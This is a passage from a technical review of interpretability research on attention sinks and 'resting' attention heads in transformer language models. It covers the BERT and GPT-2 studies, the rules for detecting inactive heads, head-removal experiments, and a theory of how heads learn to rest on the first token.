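The evidence for the two states is uneven. The 86.8% accuracy comes from a count, but the researchers ignored both special tokens when calculating it, so it shows which word the head prefers but not how much attention remains on the separator. They report that including the special tokens makes little difference for most heads. The observation about other words comes from inspecting attention maps, and the researchers set no threshold for calling a head inactive.

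A head that tracks a grammatical relation may also matter little for the model's predictions. Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested this in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, using four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. In sentences such as "The woman by the window is", they forced all four heads to attend only to "window" and measured whether the model still preferred a continuation that fits the woman ("amused") to one that fits the window ("dusty"). On a scale where 1 means the model treats the woman as the subject and 0 means it treats the window as the subject, the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. By this measure, forcing these heads did not have a reliably larger effect than forcing four random heads, although a measure based on all possible next words did show a difference. Clark and colleagues had made a more limited claim about what the heads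 had learned, even if the model does not always use it.

### The no-op hypothesis and the gradient test

Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to the separator is a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. They did so after finding evidence against another explanation, that the separator might collect a summary of its passage for other heads to use. If it did, heads should attend broadly over the passage when the separator is the current token, but they give more than 90% of their attention to the two separators.

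They tested this hypothesis with gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each attention weight would affect the loss on BERT's hidden-word task. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for this attention become very small.

The formula for the gradient shows what the test measures. Let f_j be the vector that a head would write if it gave all its attention to source j. BERT's value vectors include a constant b_V, so f_j = W_O(W_V x_j + b_V). The head's output at position i is the sum of A_ij f_j over all sources, and the gradient of the loss L is

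∂L/∂A_ij = u_i · f_j

where u_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output. The gradient is small if f_j is short, if f_j points in a direction that hardly affects the loss, or if u_i itself is small.

Softmax saturation can't explain the small gradients, because Clark and colleagues took the gradient with respect to the attention weights, after the softmax. As with induction heads, a gradient with respect to the attention scores, before the softmax, shrinks when one token gets almost all the attention, so it could be small even if the separator's vector were long and important.

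Saturation can also occur later in the network. If the model is already certain of its prediction, u_i may be small, and a small change to the head's output will have little effect whatever the source. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) reduces this problem by summing gradients as a layer's attention weights rise from zero to their normal values in 20 steps. The paper applies the method to a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In its example, the separator received a lot of attention but contributed little to the prediction, which depended most on the link between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other. This agrees with the no-op hypothesis, but covers only one head and one pair of sentences.

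A more serious limit of the test is that each gradient describes a change in one attention weight while the others stay fixed, but the softmax makes the weights sum to 1. If the separator loses 0.1 of the attention, other tokens must gain 0.1 in total, and their vectors may affect the output a great deal. Clark and colleagues conclude that attending more or less to the separator hardly changes BERT's output, but their test supports this only if the other weights stay fixed.

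A token that heads rest on may contribute nothing itself and still be necessary. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that removing the start token from a language model always trained with one raised its loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

### The first token in GPT-2

In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. Their main measurements used 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token, and in some heads the share was over 97%. Heads in the first layers gave this token little attention.

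Some of this comes from the mask, since the first position can attend only to itself and the second only to itself and the first. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token an average of about 14% in a sentence of 28 tokens, roughly the average length in the data. The observed share is about four times as high.

Vig and Belinkov inferred that tokens attend to the first position by default when nothing elsewhere is relevant. They called this "null attention" and excluded it from their analysis. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) had already described a "null pattern" in GPT-2 and suggested giving models a dedicated position for it. A dedicated position might not improve performance, but it would separate null attention from attention that concerns the first word itself.

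Neither study measured what the heads copied from the first token, so the no-op reading was based only on attention patterns. In *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky warn against leaving special tokens out of studies of BERT. They argue that if attention to these tokens affects predictions, attention between ordinary words is not enough to justify conclusions.

### Multiplying attention by vector length

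Kobayashi and colleagues applied their version of value-weighted attention, which uses the length of f_j, to BERT, using 992 of the Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues had prepared.

By weight alone, the special tokens and punctuation again stood out. Once vector length was included, their contributions were generally small. The reason is that large weights on these tokens tend to coincide with short vectors, as the rank correlations between the two show:

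| Source token | Frequency rank among about 30,000 words | Correlation between weight and vector length |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | 28 | −0.69 |
| Classification token | 50 | −0.34 |
| Periods and commas | 2 and 3 | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | – | −0.06 |

The short vectors come mainly from the heads' own weights. The lengths of the vectors that enter a head vary by about 12% around their average, while the lengths of the vectors f_j vary by about 22%. More common words also tend to have shorter vectors (a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), but they do not receive systematically more or less attention. BERT reduces the contribution of common words in general, so a short vector is not enough to identify a resting token.

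This result explains the gradient test more than it independently confirms it, since f_j appears in both. If the separator's vector is short, the gradient for its attention weight will tend to be small too. But measuring the vector's length involves no gradient, so saturation in the softmax or in later layers cannot account for the short length.

Kobayashi and colleagues also checked their measure against human judgments. They trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to match words in the two languages. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with their measure. Part of the difference came from the end-of-sentence token, which received a lot of attention but had a short vector.

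Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, later found the same combination in a BERT head that gives almost all its attention to separators, periods and commas. For some inputs, the head moves part of its attention to other tokens and makes a partial update. They also trained BERT with two modified forms of attention that make it easier for a head to write nothing. The modified models had perplexities of 4.39 and 4.45, compared with 4.49 for the ordinary version, and their heads still showed no-op behavior. One would expect this if writing nothing is useful to the model and attending to the separator is just one way to do it.

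### Removing the attention that cancels out

Vector lengths do not show whether contributions from different tokens cancel each other. *On Identifiability in Transformers* addresses this by splitting the attention matrix A into two parts. If V contains the value vectors, one per row, then

A = A_null + A_eff, with A_null V = 0

A head's attention weights can always be split into an effective part and a null part, which has no effect on the head's output, when a text has more tokens than a value vector has dimensions (64 in BERT). *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) illustrates this with one head in layer 4, whose attention to the separator and classification tokens disappears once the null part is removed.

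Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, repeated the analysis after training BERT further on each of five language tasks. They counted attention maps with vertical stripes, which appear when most positions attend to the same few tokens. The share of such maps fell from 28–36% to 5–14% in four tasks, but only from 17.6% to 14.6% in the fifth, on the sentiment of film reviews. The separator and punctuation mostly lost their prominence in the last layer, but the classification token did not.

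The last result conflicts with that of Kobayashi and colleagues, who found that the classification token also contributes little. The difference may come from the models, since they used BERT as originally trained, whereas training a classifier on the classification token's output encourages the model to put information there. The measures also differ. Effective attention removes only the part of the attention that cancels exactly, so a token with a short vector can keep a large weight.

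### What the separator may still carry

Because the separator attracts attention from across the input, it would be a convenient place to store information that many positions need. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) trained a simple model to estimate the length of a sentence from the average of BERT's token vectors. The model's accuracy fell from 0.91 in the first layer to 0.44 in the last. In the higher layers it relied mainly on separators and periods, which the paper shows keep some information about their position.

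This is compatible with the finding that heads gather little from the rest of the passage at the separator, because BERT adds position information to every token at the start, including the separator. The experiment also doesn't show that any head uses the information. A head passes on only what its OV circuit reads, and measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues show that this is usually little.

An intervention can test more directly whether a model uses a token. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) sets a token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer, leaves the attention pattern unchanged, and measures how much the representations of other tokens change. The study uses sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of another, such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", where "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". Raw attention weights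 identified the determining words worse than random scores did, and including vector lengths improved the results considerably. The intervention identified them best. This is strong evidence against treating attention weights as measures of contribution, but the study tests only whether a method finds the relevant words, so it doesn't show what each head takes from the separator.

The evidence thus rules out softmax saturation as the explanation for the separator's small effect in BERT, but particular heads may still use information stored at the separator token. Averages over many heads can hide an exception, and some attention sinks in other models pass on a substantial vector.

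## Measuring which heads rest in pretrained language models

The studies of BERT and GPT-2 identified resting heads mostly by inspecting attention maps or by averaging over many heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so counting its resting heads requires an automated rule. Some rules measure where a head attends, and others measure how large its output is. The two kinds often select different heads, so researchers also remove the selected heads and check whether the model still performs as well.

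### The first-token rule

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, score each head by the average attention that the first token receives. If A_i1 is the weight that position i gives to the first token in a text of T tokens, the score is

α = (A_11 + A_21 + … + A_T1) / T

A head has a sink on the first token if α is above 0.3. The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose this threshold. They preferred 0.3 because it is fairly strict and makes the result less sensitive to text length. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports the same overall trends in its experiments with thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5.

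The mask raises this average in short texts, as it did for GPT-2. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.074 over 64 tokens and 0.004 over 2,048. Gu and colleagues therefore always use 64 tokens. At that length, 77% of the heads in GPT-2 XL meet the rule, as do 92% in Llama-2-7B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in Llama-3-8B.

A head with a score of 0.3 still gives 70% of its attention to other tokens, so these figures do not mean that nearly all heads rest. A score of 0.5 may come from a head that gives half of its attention to the first token at every position, or from one that rests on that token at half of the positions and attends elsewhere at the other half.

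### The output-norm rule

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, measure what a head writes. They average the length of its output vector o over all positions and divide by the average for all H heads in the same layer:

ō_h = (‖o_h,1‖ + … + ‖o_h,T‖) / T

r_h = ō_h / ((ō_1 + … + ō_H) / H)

A head counts as inactive if r_h is below a threshold. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues called this rule HONOR in an early version of their study and found that a threshold of 0.478 worked best. They dropped the name in the version published at ICLR 2026, but it is a convenient shorthand.

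HONOR divides by the layer average because typical lengths vary with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1.0 might be the longest in the first layer but the shortest in the last. But this division makes the ratios in a layer always average 1, so HONOR can never select every head in a layer, even if all of them write almost nothing. The rule also leaves out the effect of W_O.

### A head on which the rules disagree

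Suppose a head rests on the second token of a 20-token text. The first token's value vector has length 2, the second token's has length 0.1, and both point in the same direction, so their contributions add.

| | Position 1 | Positions 2 to 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the first token | 1 | 0.04 | 0.088 |
| Attention to the second token | – | 0.96 | – |
| Output length | 2 | 0.176 | 0.267 |

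The first-token score is 0.088, well below 0.3, so the head counts as working by that rule. If the average output length in its layer is 1.5, its HONOR score is 0.267/1.5, or about 0.18, and the head counts as resting.

The rules can also disagree because the first-token rule classifies a busy head as resting. From the second position on, another head might give 0.6 of its attention to a first token with a value vector of length 0.1, and 0.4 to a content token with a value vector of length 5. Its first-token score is 0.62, but its average output length is about 1.96, or 1.3 times the layer average.

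HONOR also has a weakness, because it averages over the whole text. The head in this report's first worked example writes a vector of length up to 4.9 when it finds a match and 0.22 when it doesn't. With one match in 20 positions, its average is 0.45, or 0.30 of the layer average. HONOR would select this head for removal even though it had copied something useful.

### Removing the heads that each rule selects

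Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested such rules on 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. They compared 12 scores, made up of six measures, each with and without division by the layer average. The measures are attention to the first token, how concentrated the attention is, the length of the first token's value vector, the average length of all value vectors, the length of the head's output vector at the last token, and the average length of its output vectors.

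The main benchmark was MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For each question, the researchers scored all heads and set the output of the selected ones to zero, so the removed heads could differ between questions. They varied the thresholds to remove up to about 30% of heads. The table shows the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

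| Model | First-token rule | Best of the other 11 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

HONOR did best in eight of the 14 models, and the first-token rule in three. The average of 12.2% is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best of 11 scores for each model, chosen after the results were known. But this selection can hardly explain the large gap in the OLMo models.

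The study is less clear about how much the two rules overlap. In the early version, each rule selected about 14% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, and HONOR also selected 68% of the heads that the first-token rule selected. Selecting so few heads with the first-token rule took a threshold of 0.92, far above the 0.3 at which nearly every head in Llama-3-8B counts. The published version instead compares the rules on web pages, where each selects about 10% of heads and the first-token rule selects less than a fifth of the heads that HONOR does.

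Multiple-choice questions are also a lenient test, since the model only has to rank a few answers. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) permanently removed the heads with the highest first-token scores. Removing them one at a time hardly affected MMLU accuracy in any of three models. Pruning Qwen3-4B at a ratio of 12.5% lowered its average on eight multiple-choice benchmarks only from 64.9% to 64.3%, but it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math problems that require written solutions, from 86.1% to 31.7%. Gemma-3-12B lost much less on GSM8K, falling from 71.5% to 66.7%. The early version of the study by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues included an experiment on GSM8K, but the published version covers only multiple-choice benchmarks. They point out that in a written answer, wrongly removing a single head can spoil everything that follows.

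Heads that give similar shares of their attention to sinks can have opposite effects on a model's performance. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed individual heads from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, audio and text. Two of these heads gave 0.76 and 0.78 of their attention to sinks. Removing the first improved the combined result on a hallucination benchmark by 1.36%, while removing the second worsened it by 3.91%. The researchers picked these heads to illustrate opposite effects, so they may not be typical.

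### Resting tokens in other positions

The first-token rule misses heads that rest on any other token, because it counts attention to those tokens as work. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried an equivalent rule for the second token, designed for Qwen2.5-7B, but it did not generalize to other models. Some heads also split their surplus attention between two tokens. The first-token rule would miss a head that gives 0.25 to the first token and 0.70 to a comma, because 0.25 is below the 0.3 threshold.

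Delimiters are harder still to handle with a fixed rule, because their positions vary from text to text. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found that at layer 2 of Mistral-7B, the residual-stream vector at the start token was 614 times as long as the median token's. The vector at the first newline was 712 times as long, but those at the later newlines he checked had ordinary lengths. A rule for this model therefore needs to include the first newline as well as the start token, but not every newline. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* suggests looking for tokens with both a high attention weight and a short value vector.

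Gu and colleagues tested an extreme input, one token repeated for the whole text. The share of heads with a first-token sink fell to zero in Mistral-7B and both Llama models, but only to 62% in GPT-2 XL. In Mistral and Llama, position affects the attention scores but not the values. If all tokens are identical, their value vectors are too, and any weighted average of those vectors is the same vector. Every position then has the same residual stream, so the first token no longer stands out. GPT-2 adds a different position vector to each token, which keeps the first one distinct.

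This does not show that the heads in Mistral and Llama stop resting. In Llama-3-8B, the first token normally has a much shorter value vector than other tokens. If every position now has that same short vector, the heads should still write very little, even though the first-token rule counts none of them as resting.

### How the text changes the count

Gu and colleagues found almost no difference in the share of heads with a first-token sink across the 17 kinds of text in the Pile, a large training dataset. Random tokens lowered the share only from 99% to 91% in Llama-3-8B, but from 97% to 75% in Mistral-7B. However, a threshold of 0.3 misses a lot of variation between texts, because a head that scores 0.9 on one text and 0.4 on another counts as having a sink on both.

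Sandoval-Segura and colleagues instead asked which threshold would select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | First-token threshold | HONOR threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.077 | 0.457 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.109 | 0.473 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.265 | 0.435 |

A fixed first-token threshold would therefore give very different counts on these benchmarks, while HONOR's would hardly need adjusting. The first-token rule also selected heads mostly in later layers on MMLU but often in early layers on PIQA. Prompt length may explain this difference more than subject does. The PIQA prompts contained no worked examples, while the others contained five. Heads in early layers tend to spread their attention widely, but in a short prompt the first token still gets a fairly large share.

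The share of inactive heads still seems to depend on the kind of text when measured with HONOR. In the early version of the study, the researchers looked for features of 10,000 web pages that correlated with this share. The most strongly correlated feature combined the proportion of letters among a page's characters with a classifier's confidence that the page was in English. A count made only on English prose may therefore not hold for code or tables.

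### Sorting attention into twelve operations

In November 2026, Oskin published a census of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, based on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Oskin first set aside attention to sinks, defined broadly as the start token, the first 64 positions, all newlines and any token that receives more than 5% of a passage's attention, then assigned the remaining attention to twelve operations according to which token receives it. The table groups these operations and converts their shares into shares of all attention.

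| Where the attention goes | Share of non-sink attention | Share of all attention |
|---|---|---|
| Sinks | – | 59.8% |
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% | 21.1% |
| Content words further back | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| Function words and punctuation further back (outside the twelve) | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8% | 2.3% |
| The token after an earlier match (induction) | 3.4% | 1.4% |
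| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% | 1.0% |

Most heads mix several operations. For the median head, the largest operation accounts for only 23% of its non-sink attention. Oskin thinks distant function words also serve mainly to absorb attention, which would bring total surplus attention to about two-thirds.

A head can send much of its attention to sinks without resting completely. Oskin counts a head as abstaining at a position if at least 90% of its attention there goes to sinks. Half of the heads abstain at no more than 3.8% of positions, while a quarter abstain at 22.6% or more. Gu and colleagues' rule counts 97% of heads in the same model, but the two results are compatible because that rule requires only a moderate average attention to sinks in short texts.

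Oskin also took the attention that heads gave to sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens. In the two layers tested, this harmed the model more than removing the heads. This result supports the view that sink attention is mostly surplus, and that a head does damage if it has to put the surplus on ordinary tokens. However, the census does not measure value vectors, and some attention to the first 64 positions may well go to words the head is using.

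### Heads stuck on the first token in BLOOM

In the test by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, a head could be inactive on one question and active on the next. The early version counted how often each head was inactive in six models, using HONOR with a threshold of 0.478. Between 64% and 82% of heads were inactive on at most 3% of the MMLU questions. Heads that never became active were rare. Qwen2.5-14B had 12 out of 1,920.

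BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models, may have many more. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) classified 31% to 44% of the heads in four BLOOM models as collapsed, mostly because they gave more than half of their attention to the first token. The scores were either near 0 or above 0.8, so the choice of threshold mattered little. Schallon reports that the results were stable across prompts and that 15 rounds of further training did not free any of the collapsed heads. These results suggest that the heads are stuck in one state, but the study measured only attention patterns, not output lengths.

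Schallon attributes the collapse to ALiBi, BLOOM's method of encoding position, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Each head has its own slope, and Schallon claims that the heads with the steepest slopes collapse. But in the paper's table for the 16-head version, the collapsed heads are mostly numbers 9 to 15, which have the gentlest slopes. At a distance of 100 tokens, head 0 has a penalty of 70.7, which prevents almost all attention to the first token, while head 15 has a penalty of 0.39. A simpler explanation is that heads with gentle slopes can attend to the first token from anywhere, so they can rest on it. Heads with steep slopes would have to rest on something closer, which a first-token score would miss.

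To repair the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Schallon gave the collapsed heads new random query, key and value weights and set their output weights to zero, so that at first they wrote nothing. Training then changed only these heads. After two rounds of this, the number of heads that Schallon classifies as healthy rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. But a healthy head here is essentially one that no longer favors the first token, and a head with random query and key weights would tend to meet that condition anyway. Perplexity is more informative:

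| Test text | Original model | Repaired with Schallon's own texts | Repaired with web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 varied prompts | 21.45 | 28.76 | 29.59 |
| 50 web texts | 32.42 | 74.11 | 29.30 |

Both repaired models got worse on the varied prompts, and only the one trained on web text improved on web text. That improvement may come from the additional training rather than the revived heads, since no model in the comparison received the same training without the reset. In another experiment, Schallon also reset 18 heads, 14 of them already healthy, and perplexity on the training texts briefly fell further, to 12.70 from 16.99 in the original model. The repair shows that stuck heads can learn to attend elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that the model was missing useful capacity while they were at rest.

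### A procedure for identifying resting heads

No single score is reliable for every model, but each can narrow down the candidates for the next test:

1. Look at the attention pattern on several kinds of text of the same length. Record the attention to every token, not just the first, and keep the results for individual positions as well as the average. If a head uses more than one sink, add up their shares.
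2. Compare the value vectors at these sinks with others in the same head. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that the first token's value vector is typically between 0.05 and 0.30 times the usual length. At the upper end, a sink with 95% of the attention still contributes 0.285 of a typical value length, against at most about 0.05 from everything else. The head then writes a short, nearly constant vector rather than nothing.
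3. Measure the output at each position, preferably after W_O, and compare it with the layer average and with the same head's output elsewhere. This finds heads that work at only a few positions. It also catches value vectors that cancel out.
4. Remove the head's output where it seems to rest, and then everywhere. Measure the effect on varied text and on written answers as well as multiple-choice questions, and compare it with the effect of removing random heads. Gradients, as in the BERT study, are cheaper to compute but describe only small changes. Test groups of heads too, because another head may be able to do the same job. If only the second removal does harm, the head rests on some inputs and works on others. If neither does, it may be stuck at rest, or the test texts may lack the input that makes it work.

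## Heads that switch between resting and working, in small models and Llama 2

In a pretrained model, nobody knows in advance when a head should be working. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on an artificial task in which certain tokens act as triggers. The head copies a token at a trigger and otherwise rests mostly on the first token. They also worked out how training could produce these two states, then looked for them in Llama 2 and OLMo.

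### The Bigram-Backcopy task

The task has a vocabulary of 64 characters, and every sequence begins with a start token. After most characters, the next one comes at random from a bigram table based on Shakespeare's text. The three most frequent characters, "t", "e" and the space, are triggers. After a trigger, the next character is always a copy of the one before the trigger. For example, if "t" follows "r", the next character is "r" again.

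An MLP can store the bigram rule, which depends only on the current character, but copying requires an attention head. Guo and colleagues trained a model with one head and one MLP on sequences of 256 tokens, and it came close to the best possible accuracy.

At triggers, the trained head attends to the previous token. At other characters, it mostly attends to the start token, which has the shortest value vector in the sequence. The researchers then set the output of each component to zero:

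| Component removed | Prediction after ordinary characters | Prediction after triggers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Near the optimum | Near the optimum |
| Attention head | Unaffected | Worse than random guessing |
| MLP | Close to random guessing | Still much better than random guessing |

The same head is therefore essential after three characters and dispensable after the other 61.

The head does not always follow this division. At some ordinary characters it attends elsewhere, and in some sequences it rests on a trigger. Triggers can serve as resting tokens because the head hardly ever has to copy one. A trigger is followed by a copy of the ordinary character before it, so two triggers don't normally occur in a row, and their value vectors can stay short. When Guo and colleagues removed the start token from the task, the new first token did not become a resting token. The head seemed to rest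 on triggers and delimiters instead. In this task, a resting token's position seems to matter less than whether the head can do without its value.

### Mutual reinforcement

The model learned both rules within about 1,000 training steps. Attention to the start token began to rise as copying improved. After the loss had almost stopped falling, this attention kept rising and the start token's value vector kept shrinking.

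To explain this, Guo and colleagues analyzed a simplified model in which the MLP already predicts the bigram probabilities p correctly. After an ordinary character, the logits are

log p + (exp(α) β + c) / (exp(α) + M)

Here α is the attention score of the start token, and β is its value vector, with one entry per character. The other M tokens all have a score of 0. The vector c is the sum of their values, so its entry for "r" is the number of times "r" has occurred, multiplied by how strongly the head copies it. The fraction is the head's contribution. Since log p is already correct, this contribution is harmless only if it adds the same amount to every character's logit, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

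Training then forms a loop:

1. The head needs large values for ordinary characters in order to copy them after triggers. At all other positions, these values distort a prediction that was already correct.
2. A higher α takes attention away from those characters and so reduces the distortion. Training therefore raises the start token's score.
3. The gradient for β is proportional to the attention that the start token receives. As this attention grows, training more quickly removes anything in β that favors some characters over others.
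4. Attending to the start token now does even less harm, so training can raise α further.

The researchers call this loop mutual reinforcement. They also derived how fast the score should grow. If β favors no character and α is large, the distortion is roughly proportional to exp(−α), and the loss it causes is proportional to the square of that. Gradient descent changes α in proportion to the slope of the loss, so

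dα/dt ≈ C exp(−2α), which gives α ≈ ½ log t + constant

The score therefore grows like half the logarithm of training time, and each tenfold increase in training adds about 1.15. Suppose that there are 100 other tokens and that the start token has half of the attention after 1,000 steps:

| Training steps | Score of the start token | Its share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 5.76 | 0.76 |
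| 100,000 | 6.91 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.06 | 0.97 |

In the trained transformer, the score grew roughly with the logarithm of time between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. It then grew faster and leveled off at around 100,000 steps, neither of which the formula predicts. One difference is that the formula assumes plain gradient descent, while Guo and colleagues trained the model with Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients.

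The theory explains less well why the value vector becomes short. If α stays fixed at a high value, β approaches a vector whose entries are all nearly equal. This vector is harmless, but with 64 characters it still has about an eighth of the original length. When the researchers trained a version of the simplified model, the start token's value indeed settled at a noticeable constant, and it approached zero only after they added another trainable matrix.

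### Stable states without a strong sink

The proof treats the two halves of the loop separately, holding β fixed while α changes and the other way round. For the case in which both change, Guo and colleagues prove only that certain states are stable and have the lowest possible loss. These states satisfy

β = b − exp(−α) c

where b is any vector with equal entries. The equation has a solution for every α, so a high score isn't necessary. With a low score, the head attends to many tokens, and the start token's value cancels out what the others contribute.

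For example, suppose "a" has occurred twice and "b" once, and the head copies both with strength 1, so c = (2, 1). If α is 0, the start token and the three characters each get a quarter of the attention, and the head writes nothing when β = (−2, −1). But β stays the same when the counts change, so in a text with one "a" and two "b"s, this head would write (−0.25, 0.25) and wrongly favor "b". If α is 5, the β that cancels the original counts is only about (−0.013, −0.007), and the same change of text leads to an error of about 0.007 in each entry.

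The analysis assumes the same counts at every position, so it doesn't show this difference. Variation between texts plausibly explains why the trained models still reached high scores. The heads that Fesser and colleagues trained on their toy task also avoided cancellation.

### ReLU attention and deeper models

The second step of the loop depends on attention weights having to sum to one, so Guo and colleagues replaced the softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This lets a head give every token a weight of zero. The new model learned both rules within 200 steps, but the start token's score did not rise and its value vector did not shrink. Since the task was the same, this is good evidence that normalization causes the sink.

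In three-layer models, the residual-stream vector at the start token also became far longer than those at other positions, as it does in large language models. In pretrained models, the extra length comes from massive activations, which are values in a few coordinates that are far larger than the rest. The vector grew steadily throughout training with Adam but stayed at a normal length with plain stochastic gradient descent. Sinks still formed in both cases, so at least in this task, heads can rest without an unusually long vector at the start token.

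The researchers suggest that layer normalization causes the difference. Because it rescales the vector before each layer uses it, lengthening the vector has less effect the longer it gets, and the gradient shrinks. Plain gradient descent then almost stops, but Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so it keeps taking steps of about the same length. A simulation of a single number with such a shrinking gradient showed the same difference between the two optimizers.

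### Layer 16, head 25 in Llama 2

Guo and colleagues then looked for a head in Llama 2 7B that rests on one kind of text and works on another, using text from Wikipedia and from GitHub, which is mostly code. They found one in layer 16, head 25 (counting from zero). This head attended almost entirely to its resting token on three random samples of Wikipedia text, but spread its attention over many tokens on three samples from GitHub.

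The ablation supports this reading. Setting the head's output to zero considerably increased the model's loss on GitHub text but hardly changed it on Wikipedia text. A test on prose alone might therefore wrongly suggest that the head is useless.

Guo and colleagues chose head 25 because the condition for its activity is easy to describe. Two other heads in the same layer are less clear. Head 28 rests more on GitHub text than on Wikipedia text, and head 20 switches between resting and working regardless of the text's source. In the early version of their study, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that more heads rest on prose than on code, which is consistent with head 25 but not with head 28.

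The evidence for head 25 is also weaker in one respect than the evidence for the small model. In the Bigram-Backcopy task, the researchers know which tokens activate the head and what it copies, but for head 25 they show only which texts it matters for, not what it does. "Code" is a label for a whole document, and head 25 may respond to something more specific that is common in code and rare in encyclopedia articles.

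The kind of text a model is trained on may also affect which tokens its heads rest on. On prose, resting heads in Llama 2 and OLMo tend to divide their attention between the first token and the first delimiter, such as a period. In Llama 3.1 8B, they rest only on the first token. Guo and colleagues suspect that this is because delimiters carry more meaning in code, which made up about 17% of Llama 3.1's training data and at most 8% of Llama 2's. But the models differ in many other ways, and no experiment varied the share of code alone.

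### The training record of OLMo

To test whether mutual reinforcement also occurs in large models, Guo and colleagues used OLMo-7B, whose developers published versions from different stages of training. They examined layer 24 at intervals up to step 449,000, using the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold."

Attention to the first token and the period, averaged over all heads in the layer, rose quickly and then stayed between 0.9 and 1. The value vectors of these two tokens became much smaller than those of the other tokens, mainly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. During those steps, the first token's attention score also rose relative to the other tokens' scores. Its residual-stream vector grew steadily longer, as in the three-layer models.

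The theory also predicts that a resting token gets nearly the same score from every non-trigger token. The researchers tested this by adding 128 different random tokens to the end of the text, one at a time. Across these tokens, the scores for the first token and the period varied much less than the scores for other words. This result is more specific to the theory than the rise in attention, which many explanations would predict.

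Guo and colleagues describe the rise in the score as approximately logarithmic but call the evidence for this in large models inconclusive. They obtained similar results with 128 excerpts from Wikipedia, but each had only eight tokens. A head that specializes in code or in distant repetitions would rarely be active on such texts. These results therefore show how resting developed in one layer on short pieces of prose, but not how heads learned to switch between resting and working.

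The order of events is also only suggestive. Attention rose while values shrank, so each could have caused the other, or some third change in the model could have caused both. In the small models, replacing the softmax broke the loop, but Guo and colleagues did not train a version of OLMo without softmax for comparison.

### A task that makes a sink necessary

The stable states in Guo and colleagues' theory don't settle whether a trained head could work without a strong sink. In March 2026, Yuval Ran-Milo proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a head can't work without one on a similar task, regardless of how the model was trained.

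In this task, each token is a vector of at least five numbers. The first three mark it as the start token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The rest are random content, except that the start token's content is zero. Each sequence contains one trigger at a random position. At the trigger, the head must output the average of all tokens after the start token, including the trigger, and at every other position it must output zero. The model's error is its largest deviation from the correct output at any position in any possible sequence.

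By the theorem, for any small ε and δ there is an error level η such that every one-layer softmax model with error at most η gives the start token at least 1 − ε of the attention at every non-trigger position, in at least 1 − δ of all sequences.

The basic idea is that a head has only one OV circuit. It can't make the values of ordinary tokens short, because it needs them at the trigger. So the QK circuit has to keep attention away from those tokens everywhere else, and only the start token can take the surplus. For positions before the trigger, the proof is by contradiction:

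1. At the first position, the head can attend only to the start token, and it must write zero. The vector that it writes from the start token therefore has a length of at most η.
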